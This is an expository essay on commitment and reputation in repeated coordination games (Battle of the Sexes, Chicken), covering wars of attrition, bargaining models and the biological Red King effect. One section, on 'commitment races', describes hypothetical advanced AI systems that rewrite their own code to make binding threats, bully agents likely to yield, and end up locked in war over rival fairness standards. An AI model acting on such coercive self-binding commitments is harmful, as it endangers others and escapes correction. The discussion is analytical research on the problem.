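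"Sufficiently more patient" can be a demanding condition. In Chicken, with a prior of 0.01 and a column player whose discount factor is 0.9, the tightest version of the estimate in Schmidt's proof still allows column to hold out for roughly 150,000 rounds, compared with six for opponents who play once. The 150,000-round figure is only an upper limit from a general proof, and the real wait may be far shorter, but row would have to be extraordinarily patient for the proof to guarantee it anything useful.

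Row still gets some protection when interests don't conflict in this sense. *Reputation and Commitment in Two-Person Repeated Games without Discounting* (Cripps and Thomas, 1995) finds the best possible guarantee for players who care equally about all rounds. *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent* (Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues, 1996) describes a similar bound for a row player who discounts but is far more patient than column.

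In the running example, this bound is 4/3. Column won't accept less than its minmax payoff of 2/3 indefinitely. If row always plays A, column has to match it in at least two-thirds of the rounds to average that much, and row gets 2 in each of those rounds. So a very patient row player does better by passing for an inflexible one than by giving way, which yields 1. But it can't be sure of getting the 1.5 that alternation yields.

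### When both players are equally patient

Row often can't count on even that much if column is equally patient. *Some Asymptotic Results in Discounted Repeated Games of One-Sided Incomplete Information* (Cripps and Thomas, 2000) shows that if row is far more patient than column, a little doubt about row's type can sharply change the set of possible equilibrium payoffs. But if they are equally patient and the doubt is small enough, something close to the folk theorem holds.

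Cripps and Thomas had earlier shown that this can turn out badly even in a game where the players have no conflict. Each gets 1 if row plays U and column plays L, and 0 otherwise, and there is some chance that row is committed to U. If both players are patient enough and that chance is small enough, there are equilibria in which both get almost nothing, although one might expect column to play L after row has played U a few times.

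In these equilibria, column plays R for a long time because it fears playing L too early. If it plays L when row plays D, the players move to an equilibrium in which both get 0 from then on. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and column plans to switch to L in the next round. Switching now would gain it one extra point, which is worth 1% of all its future payoffs, so a 1% chance that row plays D is enough to make it wait. But if column expects U with probability 99%, seeing U raises row's reputation by only about 1%.

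At that rate, column's belief would take about 460 rounds to rise from 0.01 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.999, column loses only a tenth as much by waiting a round, so a 0.1% chance of D is enough to deter it, and the rise takes about 4,600 rounds. In the full equilibrium, the chance of D varies from round to round. Row values distant payoffs more than before, but it has to wait correspondingly longer for them.

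Celentani and colleagues give an example in which being more patient than column doesn't solve the problem for row. Each player gets 2 from its own favourite outcome, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that row is committed to aiming for its favourite. If both discount factors are at least 0.99 and row is at least as patient as column, there is an equilibrium in which a flexible row gets only 1.

Chicken is again an exception. Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer (2005) prove in *Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests* that reputation works between equally patient players if two conditions hold. Column's best reply to row's commitment must leave column with its minmax payoff, and it must give row the highest payoff row could get without pushing column below that level. Chicken meets both conditions when row commits to going straight, because column's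 best reply is to swerve, which gives row 3.5 and column its minmax payoff of 1.5.

The number of crashes stays limited however patient the two players are, because column can't expect a reward for holding out. A flexible row player who could soon get nearly 3.5 a round by going straight won't reveal its flexibility for much less. But if row is getting nearly 3.5, column must be getting close to 1.5, which it could have had by swerving at once. Column therefore has reason to risk a crash only if it sees a substantial chance that row will swerve right away, and it can't go on believing in that chance after row has gone straight several times.

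This result holds only if the column player thinks its opponent is unlikely to be some other unusual type, such as one that would richly reward it for holding out. The column player must also be known not to be a commitment type, because otherwise both players have a reason to hold out.

Battle of the Sexes fails the first condition because column gets 1, not 2/3, by accommodating. Cripps and colleagues cite a theorem of Chan's which implies that, when the players are equally patient and move simultaneously, nearly every outcome the folk theorem allows remains possible in such a game. Row might get 2 but might also get much less.

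### Giving the partner a chance to find out

Column holds out in these equilibria because it can't tell what would happen if it gave in. Celentani and colleagues show that noise can solve this problem. Suppose both players see only an imperfect record of play, in which column's B sometimes shows up as an A. Row then reacts as it would to real accommodation, and column learns that row doesn't punish accommodation. Noise therefore helps to restore the value of commitment here, although a little noise threatened it in Bagwell's single-play game.

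If column is patient and row is much more patient, row gets nearly the highest payoff that leaves column with its minmax payoff. In Battle of the Sexes, this is close to 2. Row needs more patience as errors become rarer, because column then has fewer chances to learn.

A noisy record also lets row build a reputation for a more complicated strategy than always playing one action. In Celentani and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. When errors are rare, a patient row player can get nearly 1.5 a round by defecting every other round while its partner always cooperates, out of fear of what would happen otherwise.

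Celentani and colleagues suggest that Row might be "more patient" in practice if it is a single player who meets many column players in turn, each of whom can see the whole record. Row then has more future rounds at stake than any of its partners.

A reputation for commitment can benefit a player even against an equally patient opponent if the two move in turn. *Reputation with Long Run Players* (Atakan and Ekmekci, 2008) studies games in which one player moves first in each round and the other sees the move before replying. Suppose column moves first, which would favour column in a single round. Now suppose the game is repeated and there is some chance that row is committed to A. If column plays A, row would have to give up 2 points and its reputation to punish column. A flexible row would never do that, so column can safely play A. Atakan and Ekmekci prove that a patient row player gets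 nearly 2 in every perfect equilibrium (one that doesn't rely on empty threats), as long as other commitment types are unlikely enough.

With simultaneous moves, row chooses without knowing whether column has accommodated. The threat to punish column therefore doesn't reduce row's payoff unless column refuses to accommodate.

### A partner who can end the relationship

These results all assume that row will have enough rounds to build its reputation. Suppose instead that every mismatch in the running example has a 10% chance of ending the relationship, after which neither player earns anything. If column held out for the full 11 rounds, the relationship would survive with probability 0.9¹¹, or about 31%. Row could then expect an average of only 0.63 a round, even if it didn't discount the future, so it would do better to give way from the start.

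Luo (2025), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, studies a patient player who faces short-lived opponents in games where everyone's actions affect the chance that the game ends for good. Luo proves that reputation can become useless in these games, even if the opponents see the player's actions perfectly. Depending on how actions affect the chance of ending, the player can have one equilibrium with an enormous payoff and another with almost nothing. In the bad equilibrium, the player expects a reward for revealing that it is flexible, but revealing this makes the game very likely to end before the reward arrives. Without the risk of exit, Levine and Fudenberg's bound would rule out such an outcome.

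Luo also finds conditions that restore the value of reputation. The player must value the future enough to justify keeping up the commitment, given what it could get after losing its reputation. The opponents must also act the same way whenever they have the same beliefs about the player's type. In a chain store game where the incumbent may lose its position by sharing a market, these conditions guarantee the incumbent its Stackelberg payoff. Without the condition on the opponents' behaviour, it may get only its minmax payoff.

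Luo's model assumes that the patient player has an action that is best for it in any single round, whatever the others do. Row has no such action in Battle of the Sexes, so the positive result doesn't carry over directly. How much row can gain there depends on how soon column gives in. With a 10% risk of exit at each mismatch, a row player who doesn't discount can expect 1.8 a round if column gives in after one round. If column takes six rounds, row can expect 1.06, and if column takes seven, row would have done better to play B from the beginning.

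## What happens when both sides refuse to move?

The column player can also refuse to move. Suppose the husband and wife in Schelling's telephone example each leave a message naming a different restaurant and then switch off their phones. Each has made the move that works against a flexible partner, but because both have committed, they go to different restaurants and eat alone.

### Commit or adapt

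Suppose each player in the running example must permanently choose, before play begins, whether to commit to its own favourite action or adapt to the other player. Two committed players never match, so each earns 0. If one commits and the other adapts, the committed player earns 2 and the adapter earns 1. Two adapters earn *v* each, where *v* depends on how they settle on their actions.

| | Column commits | Column adapts |
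|---|---|---|
| **Row commits** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Row adapts** | 1, 2 | *v*, *v* |

If *v* is below 2, this is a form of Chicken, because the best reply to a committed player is to adapt and the best reply to an adapter is to commit. There are two equilibria in which one player commits and the other adapts, but two identical players can't tell which of them should do which. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits with a probability *c* that makes committing and adapting equally good:

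2(1 − *c*) = *c* + *v*(1 − *c*), so *c* = (2 − *v*)/(3 − *v*).

Each player then expects 2/(3 − *v*).

| How two adapters would play | *v* | Chance that each commits | Chance of a clash | Each player expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They alternate | 3/2 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 4/3 |
| They play the mixed equilibrium | 2/3 | 4/7 | 16/49 | 6/7 |

The option to commit lowers each player's payoff from 1.5 to 1.33 if they would otherwise have alternated. If they would otherwise have played the mixed equilibrium, it raises both payoffs, even though they now clash about a third of the time. An adapter gets 1 when the partner commits and *v* when the partner also adapts, so a chance that the partner will commit raises the adapter's payoff only if *v* is below 1.

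In both cases the players would do better to toss a coin to decide who commits, which would give each of them an average payoff of 1.5.

### Choosing when to move

In 1990 Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky studied a game in which players choose when to move as well as what to do. Each player must act in one of two periods. A player who waits sees what the other did in the first period, if anything, and can respond to it. If both act in the same period, neither sees the other's choice beforehand.

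In the running example, a player who waits can match any partner who has already moved. Suppose that if both wait, they play the mixed equilibrium. Committing then means moving early with one's own favourite action, adapting means waiting, and *v* is 2/3. But players can now also move early with the *partner's* favourite. Against a partner who commits 4/7 of the time and otherwise waits, this guarantees a payoff of 1, more than the expected 6/7 from either committing or waiting.

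In the new symmetric equilibrium, each player moves early with its own favourite with probability 8/15, moves early with the partner's favourite with probability 1/15, and waits with probability 6/15. Each player's expected payoff is 14/15, still slightly less than the worse-off player gets in either match.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1993), in *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing*, worked out which equilibria of the original game can still occur when players choose when to move, and most mixed equilibria can't. If my partner will randomise in the first period, I would rather wait and match whatever it plays. But if I am sure to wait, my partner should stop randomising and commit to its favourite action.

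The pure equilibria all survive, because if each player expects the other to play A immediately, neither can do better than to play A immediately too, and the same is true of B. Van Damme and Hurkens call an equilibrium "commitment robust" if neither player would gain by leading. Battle of the Sexes has no such equilibrium, because whoever gets the smaller share would rather have led. In the assurance game, mutual cooperation is commitment robust.

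Even that doesn't guarantee cooperation. Van Damme and Hurkens describe a game in which matching on one action gives each player 2 and matching on the other gives each 1. Both may commit early to the worse action if each expects the other to do so and fears that they will fail to coordinate in the second period. To exclude this outcome, Van Damme and Hurkens had to use stricter definitions of equilibrium, which are better suited to populations whose behaviour evolves than to two people reasoning about each other.

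The possibility of a muddle also undermines Hamilton and Slutsky's claim that, leaving aside dominated strategies, the only pure equilibria between two competing firms are those in which one leads and the other follows. Van Damme and Hurkens point out that both firms may instead move early and produce their usual simultaneous-move quantities. Moving early can be better than waiting if the firms might overproduce by mistake in the second period.

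Adding more periods does not settle the outcome. In another of their examples, the prediction depends on whether the number of periods is odd or even. Experiments haven't supported the leader-follower prediction either. *To commit or not to commit* reports that leader-follower outcomes were extremely rare in a laboratory version of Hamilton and Slutsky's game. In a variant where firms first announce when they will produce, theory predicts that both will choose the first period, but Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005), in *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, found that a substantial proportion of people chose the second.

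### Waiting for the other to give in

A clash in the commit-or-adapt game lasts forever. If the players are only pretending to be committed, either can end it by giving in. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) analyses one in which each side may be bluffing.

Suppose that row always plays A and column always plays B until one of them concedes, after which they match on the winner's favourite for good. Each player has a small probability of being truly stubborn, in which case it never concedes. Let *r* be the discount rate, the fraction of its value that a payoff loses with each round of delay. (A rate of 0.01 corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.99.)

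A flexible column player can concede now and get 1 a round from here on. If it waits one more round, it loses *r* × 1 through the delay. But if row concedes in that round, with probability *λ*, column gets 2 instead of 1. Column is willing both to wait and to concede only if the cost and the benefit are equal:

*λ* × (2 − 1) = *r* × 1, so *λ* = *r*.

If row conceded at a faster rate, column would simply wait. The same calculation applies to row, so each side concedes at rate *r*.

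Only flexible players concede, so each player's reputation for stubbornness grows at rate *r* as the standoff continues. Say that row starts with a 2% chance of being stubborn and column with 1%. At *r* = 0.01, row's reputation would reach certainty after about 391 rounds and column's after about 461.

However, the probabilities that each player is stubborn have to reach 1 at the same moment. If row's probability got there first, a flexible column player would know that waiting was hopeless and would concede at once. A flexible row player would foresee this and stop conceding shortly before, which contradicts the steady rate of concession. Column is initially less likely to be stubborn, so it has to catch up at the start by conceding immediately with probability 1/2. If it doesn't concede, Bayes' rule raises the chance that it is stubborn from 1% to 2%, the same as row's.

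Row therefore gets 2 half the time. Otherwise it enters a standoff worth 1 to it, the same as giving in, so its expected payoff is 1.5. Column's expected payoff is 1. Abreu and Gul prove that this equilibrium is unique.

In the running example, the chance of an immediate concession is 1 minus the ratio of the weaker player's probability of being stubborn to the stronger player's. That chance is 1/2 whether the probabilities are 1% and 2% or one in a million and two in a million. If the probabilities are equal, nobody concedes at the start and each player expects a payoff of 1 a round. Together they could have had 3 a round, so the standoff loses them a third of the available payoff.

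That bleak result depends on both players making the same extreme demand. Suppose column asks only for alternation while row still insists on A, and they earn nothing until they agree. Conceding gives row 1.5 and column 1, and either would get only 0.5 more if the other conceded first. To keep each other willing to wait, column must concede at rate 3*r* and row at only 2*r*, so column's reputation for stubbornness grows faster. If each has a 1% chance of being stubborn, row must concede immediately with probability 0.78, and the expected payoffs are about 1.39 for column and 1.5 for row.

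Greedier demands thus weaken a player's position. If the chance of stubbornness is one in a million on each side, the row player concedes immediately 99% of the time. Abreu and Gul show that when both players can choose from a wide range of demands, delay disappears as stubbornness becomes very unlikely, and the more patient player gets the larger share. Once the players have made their demands, the order in which they can make offers doesn't affect the outcome, provided both can make offers often.

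### Standoffs in repeated games

Atakan and Ekmekci found the same kind of standoff in repeated games in which both players may be commitment types. They prove that as the rounds become very short, the equilibrium payoffs approach those of the war of attrition. In Battle of the Sexes, one of their examples, each player insists on its favourite outcome and earns 0 until one of them gives in and accepts 1.

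Like the result about one-sided reputation, the proof covers Battle of the Sexes only if one player sees the other's move before choosing in each round, since otherwise the players can't be sure what conceding will lead to. The proof covers Chicken even when the players move simultaneously.

The concession rate in any of these games is *r* times what a player loses by waiting instead of yielding, divided by what it gains if the other yields first. The table compares the running example with Littman and Stone's version of Chicken and a version in which each driver loses 10 in a crash. In all three games, *r* is 0.01 and both players have the same, very small chance of being stubborn.

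| Game | Payoff during the standoff | Payoff from yielding | Payoff from winning | Each side concedes at rate | Average length in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 0 | 1 | 2 | *r* | 50 |
| Chicken, mild crash | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.25*r* | 200 |
| Chicken, severe crash | −10 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.75*r* | 9 |

The severe crash shortens the standoff just enough to offset the extra damage, so each driver's expected payoff is 1.5 in both versions of Chicken, the same as for swerving at the start. Atakan and Ekmekci find that when one player is more plausibly stubborn, that player does better if the standoff hurts the opponent more and worse if it hurts that player more.

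### Commitments that might not hold

A union leader who has publicly demanded a 10% raise can still settle for less, though she may lose her job. Whether two such commitments lead to deadlock depends on what each side knows about how much the other would lose by backing down. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) explains that if both sides know these losses and can choose whether to accept them, commitments typically affect only the terms of the agreement.

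In the running example, suppose that backing down reduces row's payoff by 2 and column's by 0.5. After a clash, both players get 0 if neither backs down. Row would rather keep the 0, because backing down would give it 1 − 2 = −1. Column would rather back down, because that would give it 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Column can work this out in advance, so it doesn't commit.

In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, both sides make demands before they know how much they would lose by backing down. If the demands clash, each side learns how much it would lose but not how much the other would, and both decide at the same time whether to stand firm. Each may stand firm in the hope that the other would lose little by backing down, so they can end in deadlock even though both would have preferred a deal.

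In Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen's 2008 model, trying to commit slightly lowers a side's payoff and succeeds with probability *q*. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* summarises their finding that if commitments can fail, both sides may be unable to avoid attempting aggressive, incompatible ones.

Suppose two people can share a pie worth 1. Each can try to commit to taking practically all of it, and they split it evenly if neither is committed. If your rival tries, the attempt succeeds 90% of the time, and you then get nothing whether you are committed or not. If it fails, you get the whole pie if you are committed and half if you aren't. So you lose nothing by trying except the small effort it takes, and your rival is in the same position. Both of you try, and 81% of the time you both succeed and get nothing. Each of you expects less than a tenth of the pie, instead of the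 half you would get if neither tried.

If attempts to commit never failed, a player facing a committed rival would have no reason to try to commit too, so one side could commit and the other give way. Slightly unreliable commitments therefore make conflict more certain than perfectly reliable ones do.

Battle of the Sexes is less dangerous because a player who gives way still gets 1. Suppose a player whose attempt to commit fails can see whether the other's attempt succeeded, and two uncommitted players alternate. Both players then always try to commit if attempts succeed less than a third of the time. If attempts are more reliable, players in the symmetric equilibrium try less often. Either way, the chance of a clash never exceeds 1/9, the chance in the original commit-or-adapt game.

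Commitments may also wear off. In Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), *Tough negotiations*, negotiators commit to incompatible offers and agree once one of the commitments lapses by chance. This produces a war of attrition without any truly stubborn types. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster.

With more than two people, the outcome depends on the voting rule. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that a wasteful equilibrium always exists if everyone has to agree. Efficient equilibria also exist, but only if the group is small enough and commitments are likely enough to hold. If a majority can decide, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the majority can leave out someone who has committed to an excessive demand.

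When Chlaß and Miettinen let people commit before dividing 12 euros, pairs agreed much more often than these models might suggest. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Even when both could commit at the same time, most committed to roughly an even split, and nearly every pair reached a deal in the later rounds. Refusals remained common in the same game without commitments.

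### Racing to commit

Every player discussed so far knows what game it is playing, but Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries about agents that commit before they have thought properly about what to commit to. These agents choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats.

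For such an agent, learning about others is risky. If it finds out that another agent has already committed, its best reply is to accommodate. If it commits before finding out, the other may have to accommodate instead. An agent is therefore first in this race if it commits without knowing of the other's commitment and the other learns of its commitment before committing, regardless of clock time.

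Kokotajlo gives an example of how this could go wrong between two advanced AI systems. Each modifies itself early on to punish anyone who bullies it, but they disagree about what counts as bullying. One judges fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war.

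The two standards can differ a lot. Suppose two parties share a cake of 100 slices and one can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each party 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives 33 to the party with the limit and 67 to the other. If each party insists on the standard that favours it, their demands total 117 slices, and each believes it is only asking for what is fair.

One objection is that no intelligent agent would make such an obviously dangerous commitment. Kokotajlo answers that the agents would be better off as a group if they all learned more first, but each has a reason to move sooner, when it knows less. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that software could make binding commitments by altering its own code, and that some AI systems might have little fear of retaliation or a bad reputation. He admits that reputation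 outweighs the temptation to bully in most ordinary situations, and he isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

Another reply is that a well-designed agent wouldn't reward an early commitment. In the running example, suppose column thinks 1.5 is a fair share for each player. If row insists on A, column accommodates with probability just under 3/4 and otherwise refuses permanently. Row then expects slightly less than 1.5, so it gains nothing by insisting.

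If row has committed anyway, this rule lowers column's expected payoff to 0.75, from the 1 it could have had by always accommodating. Column makes up for this loss only if the rule deters other demands, and the rule can't deter a player who committed without learning of it. Still, the rule makes disagreements about fairness less wasteful. If a player who wants 67 slices meets one who thinks 50 is fair, the second accepts about 75% of the time, so on average they waste a quarter of the cake instead of all of it.

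*The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1995) offers some support for a rule of this kind. When the size of the pie is certain, evolution in its model favours players who accept half or more and reject anything less. When the size is uncertain, more flexible players tend to survive as well. Their flexibility attracts greedy players, and some bargaining then ends in conflict.

If an agent gives in because it knows about the other side's commitment, it could also choose not to find out. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued in April 2025 that an agent could resist pressure by making its own commitment before working out what the other would do. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

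*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) treats refusing information as a gamble. An agent may block information until it can make a more sophisticated commitment, so that the other side sees no point in committing to a high demand in the meantime, but the other side may be doing the same. The post also considers conditional commitments, such as demanding everything from an agent that would provably accept this, and otherwise accepting no less than half. Two agents with policies like these don't have to choose between rigid demands and surrender, but they can still make incompatible demands.

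A reader's comment on that post proposes limiting the damage when they don't. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Their final shares *x* satisfy

*x* = 49 − 0.5(51 − *x*),

so each ends up with 47%, and they lose only 6% of the pie between them. Larger overlaps are much more expensive. Under the same rule, two agents who each demand 60% end up with 20%, and if each demands two-thirds, they destroy the whole pie.

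## Is it enough to adapt more slowly than the partner?

In many partnerships both sides adapt, but one adapts faster. Biologists encountered this case when they asked how two species that benefit each other come to divide the benefit. For example, some ants protect butterfly larvae from predators and feed on the honeydew that the larvae produce. The ants benefit from getting more honeydew for less guarding, while the larvae benefit from the reverse.

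In *The Red King effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) argue that when two species benefit each other, the slower-evolving one is likely to get the larger share. Biologists had mostly assumed that fast evolution is an advantage. In the Red Queen effect, for example, a parasite and its host each have to keep up with the other's evolution. In a book chapter from the same year, Bergstrom and Lachmann explain that slow evolution in effect restricts a species' options, so that it can commit to threats. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, compares this to Schelling's driver who wins a game of Chicken by throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

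A player that adapts slowly can still change course, and will eventually swerve. Whether adapting more slowly than the partner is enough depends on the payoffs and on where the two players start.

### Bergstrom and Lachmann's model

Each member of either species is generous or selfish. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, restate the payoffs. When a selfish individual meets a generous one, the selfish one gets 2 and the generous one gets 1. Two selfish individuals get nothing, and two generous ones get 1.5 each. If we read "selfish" as holding out and "generous" as giving way, the game is Battle of the Sexes, except that two players who both give way get 1.5 each instead of 0.

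Both species are infinitely large, members meet at random, and there are no mutations. An action spreads within a species at a rate proportional to how much more it earns than the species' average (the replicator dynamics). Each species also has its own speed, which multiplies these rates. The starting proportions determine which species ends up entirely selfish and which ends up entirely generous.

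The starting points that lead to an outcome form its basin of attraction. When both species evolve at the same speed, the two basins are the same size. If one evolves eight times as fast, the basin of the outcome that favours the slower species grows substantially. *The Red King Effect* also reports that population structure increases the slower species' advantage. Speed only moves the boundary between the basins, without changing which outcomes are stable. *From friend to foe and back* finds the same in a model of hosts and partners whose relationship can turn hostile.

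Bergstrom and Lachmann's result depends on the 1.5. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* that it holds only if two players who both give way get more than 1 each. If they get less than 1, the faster species has the larger basin, and in the running example they get 0.

### The two speeds in Battle of the Sexes

Let *x* be the probability that row plays A and *y* the probability that column does. A then earns row 3*y* − 1 more than B does, and it earns column 3*x* − 2 more, so their best replies change at the familiar thresholds of *y* = 1/3 and *x* = 2/3. With speeds *s*₁ and *s*₂, the replicator dynamics are

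d*x*/d*t* = *s*₁ *x*(1 − *x*)(3*y* − 1)

d*y*/d*t* = *s*₂ *y*(1 − *y*)(3*x* − 2).

The factors *x*(1 − *x*) and *y*(1 − *y*) slow change when a player almost always plays the same action. These equations also approximate two multiplicative-weights learners with small learning rates *s*₁ and *s*₂.

Suppose column adapts twice as fast as row, and each starts out insisting on its own favourite, with *x* = 0.9 and *y* = 0.1. Both are doing badly, so both begin to give way. Row's probability of A initially falls at a rate of 0.063 and column's rises at 0.126. Row stops giving way once column's probability rises above 1/3, because A is then row's best reply, and column stops once row's falls below 2/3, because B is then column's best reply. Column reaches 1/3 first, while row is still at about 0.85, so they end up matching on A, the slower player's favourite.

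If both players instead start by playing A with probability 0.5, row is better off playing A and column is better off playing B, so each moves towards its own favourite. By the time column's probability of A has fallen to 1/3, row's has risen only to about 0.55. Row's best reply is now B, so they end up matching on B, the favourite of column, who this time is the faster player.

Adapting more slowly than the partner helps only once both sides are insisting on their positions, because the side that gives way first does worse. While they are still taking up positions, the side that does so first has the advantage.

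We can find these crossing points without a simulation, because the quantity

*s*₂ ln[*x*²(1 − *x*)] − *s*₁ ln[*y*(1 − *y*)²]

stays constant along every path. It also shows how far slowness can make up for a weaker start. If column starts at 0.1 and the speeds are equal, row has to start above 0.9 to win. If column is twice as fast, row has to start above about 0.85, and if column is eight times as fast, above 0.77. However fast column is, row must start above 2/3.

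Here is how often the slower player gets its favourite when the other is eight times as fast and every pair of starting probabilities is equally likely:

| Where they start | Share of starts | Slower player wins |
|---|---|---|
| Both holding out (*x* > 2/3, *y* < 1/3) | 1/9 | 78% |
| Both inclined to give way (*x* < 2/3, *y* > 1/3) | 4/9 | 20% |
| One holding out, the other giving way | 4/9 | 50% |
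| All starts | 1 | 40% |

Swapping "hold out" and "give way" turns this game's pair of equations into those of Bergstrom and Lachmann's game, apart from the overall speed, so in their game the slower side wins from about 60% of starting points.

The 40% figure assumes, for convenience, that all starting points are equally likely. Two firms that have each used their own standard for years will probably begin by insisting on it, which gives the advantage to the firm that adapts more slowly. Two newcomers with no habits are more like the pair that started at 0.5.

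A slow player stays near where it began, whereas a Stackelberg leader chooses its position. If row starts at 0.5 and hardly moves, column learns to play B, as it would against a player permanently committed to that mixture, and row then slowly follows.

### The coin-toss test

In symmetric games like these, the faster side has the larger basin if holding out is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to hold out or give way. If giving way is the better reply, the slower side has the larger basin.

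This is because the better reply to a partner who chooses by coin toss is also the better reply to most starting mixtures. If that reply is to give way, both sides are retreating in most of the contested starts, and whoever retreats more slowly wins. If it is to hold out, both sides are moving toward holding out in most of them, and whoever gets there faster wins. The table applies the test to the running example, Bergstrom and Lachmann's game and the two versions of Chicken discussed earlier. The last column gives the share of starts from which the slower side wins when its partner adapts almost instantly.

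| Game | Holding out against a coin toss | Giving way against a coin toss | Slower side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Chicken, mild crash | 2.25 | 2.25 | 50% |
| Bergstrom and Lachmann's game | 1 | 1.25 | 67% |
| Chicken, severe crash | −3.25 | 2.25 | 96% |

The steering-wheel comparison works well if crashes are terrible, but in Littman and Stone's mild version of Chicken, the speed of adaptation does not affect the size of the basins of attraction.

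### More partners, and rewards for giving way

An ant colony interacts with a group of larvae, so Gokhale and Traulsen let each individual interact with 19 members of the other species. Everyone gets a benefit of 2 if at least one individual in the group is generous, and the generous ones split a cost of 1. With a single partner, an individual does better by being generous if the partner is generous less than two-thirds of the time. With 19 partners, it does better by being generous only if each partner is generous less than about 6% of the time, because otherwise another individual will probably bear the cost.

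From almost every starting point, both species now evolve toward selfishness, and the faster one wins from most of them. This reversal also occurs in small groups. With the same payoffs and only two partners each, the threshold has already fallen to about 44%, below the 50% at which the advantage changes sides.

Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, add a reward for cooperating to a game of this kind. The species that adapts faster gets more without the reward, but the slower one gets more once the reward is large enough. When both species receive the same reward, it never shifts the advantage from the slower species to the faster one.

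In the running example, suppose a player receives a bonus *g* whenever it plays the partner's favourite action. Against a partner that chooses by coin toss, holding out earns 1 and giving way earns 0.5 + *g*. Giving way therefore earns more once *g* is above 0.5, which favours the slower player. But the bonus also narrows the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs. At *g* = 0.75 the winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1.75, and when *g* is above 1 the loser gets more than the winner.

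The number of participants on each side also matters. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, a slow-evolving host with many fast-evolving partners tends to get more if each partner has only that one host. If the partners also have many hosts, like fungi that live on the roots of several plants, the faster side tends to get more. Even when both species evolve at the same speed, the one with fewer participants gets more.

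A related effect appears outside coordination games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two species, Frean and Abraham (*Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, 2003) found that the fast-adapting species became highly cooperative while the slow one gave little in return.

### Small populations and the long run

In an infinite population without mutations, the first match is permanent. Veller and colleagues simulated finite populations, in which mutants appear and chance can spread an action that earns less. They also distinguished several meanings of "slow evolution": long generations, rare mutations, a small population, or weak selection (payoffs have little influence on who reproduces).

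Over 50 generations, their results resembled Bergstrom and Lachmann's. Larger populations and those with shorter generations or stronger selection did better when the payoff for mutual giving way was 0.5, but worse when it was 1.5. Mutation rates had little effect.

After 50,000 generations, the starting point and generation length no longer mattered, and the effects of selection strength and population size had reversed. Weak selection and small populations now helped in the game with a payoff of 0.5 and hurt in the game with a payoff of 1.5.

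To see why, suppose the two populations in the running example are matched on A, so column's members get 1 and row's get 2. To leave this match, one population has to drift into playing B. A column mutant who plays B loses 1, while a row mutant loses 2, so the change usually starts when some of column's members, who have the worse deal, hold out for B by accident.

Escaping a bad match is much easier under weak selection. With 50 individuals and the weaker of Veller and colleagues' two selection strengths, a single holdout's descendants take over about once in 200 tries. With selection ten times as strong, this happens about once in 1.3 billion tries. A weakly selected population can therefore escape a bad match by chance, while its strongly selected partner stays stuck.

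Small differences in selection strength can also matter. Veller and colleagues raised one population's selection strength from 0.15 to 0.16, with 100 individuals on each side. The time that population spent in its favourite match, relative to the other match, fell by 30% when the payoff for mutual giving way was 0.8 and rose by 35% when the payoff was 1.5.

How much this matters depends on how long populations take to reach the long run. Populations of 50 took roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations, and the time grows exponentially with population size when selection is strong. In practice, large populations will stay in whichever match they reach first.

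### When a minority meets a majority

Two human groups can learn at different speeds even if their members are identical. Suppose one group makes up 10% of a population and people meet at random. Its members meet someone from the majority nine times as often as majority members meet someone from the minority, so they learn to deal with the other group much sooner. Bruner, in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, showed that this difference in learning speed alone can produce a lasting disadvantage for the minority, without any prejudice. He called this the cultural Red King effect.

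O'Connor tested the idea with simulated people who divided a resource of 10. Each could demand a low amount *L*, exactly 5, or the remainder, 10 − *L*. If two demands added up to more than 10, both people got nothing. Everyone remembered a limited number of past encounters with each group and made the demand that was the best response to them. When *L* was 3, 4 or 4.5, the larger the majority was, the more likely it was to end up making the high demand, and at some settings this became almost certain. When *L* was 1 or 2, the minority had a small advantage.

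A version of the coin-toss test accounts for the switch. Against a partner who makes each of the three demands equally often, the low demand earns *L* and the high demand earns (10 − *L*)/3. When *L* is 4, the low demand earns 4 and the high demand earns 2, so a fast learner soon starts asking for little. When *L* is 2, the low demand earns 2 and the high demand earns 2.67, so a fast learner does better asking for a lot than asking for little. The two demands earn the same amount when *L* is 2.5.

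Several realistic additions helped the majority in O'Connor's simulations:

- **Risk aversion.** If people value each extra unit less than the one before, a safe low demand looks better. With *L* at 2, this was enough to turn the minority's advantage into a disadvantage.
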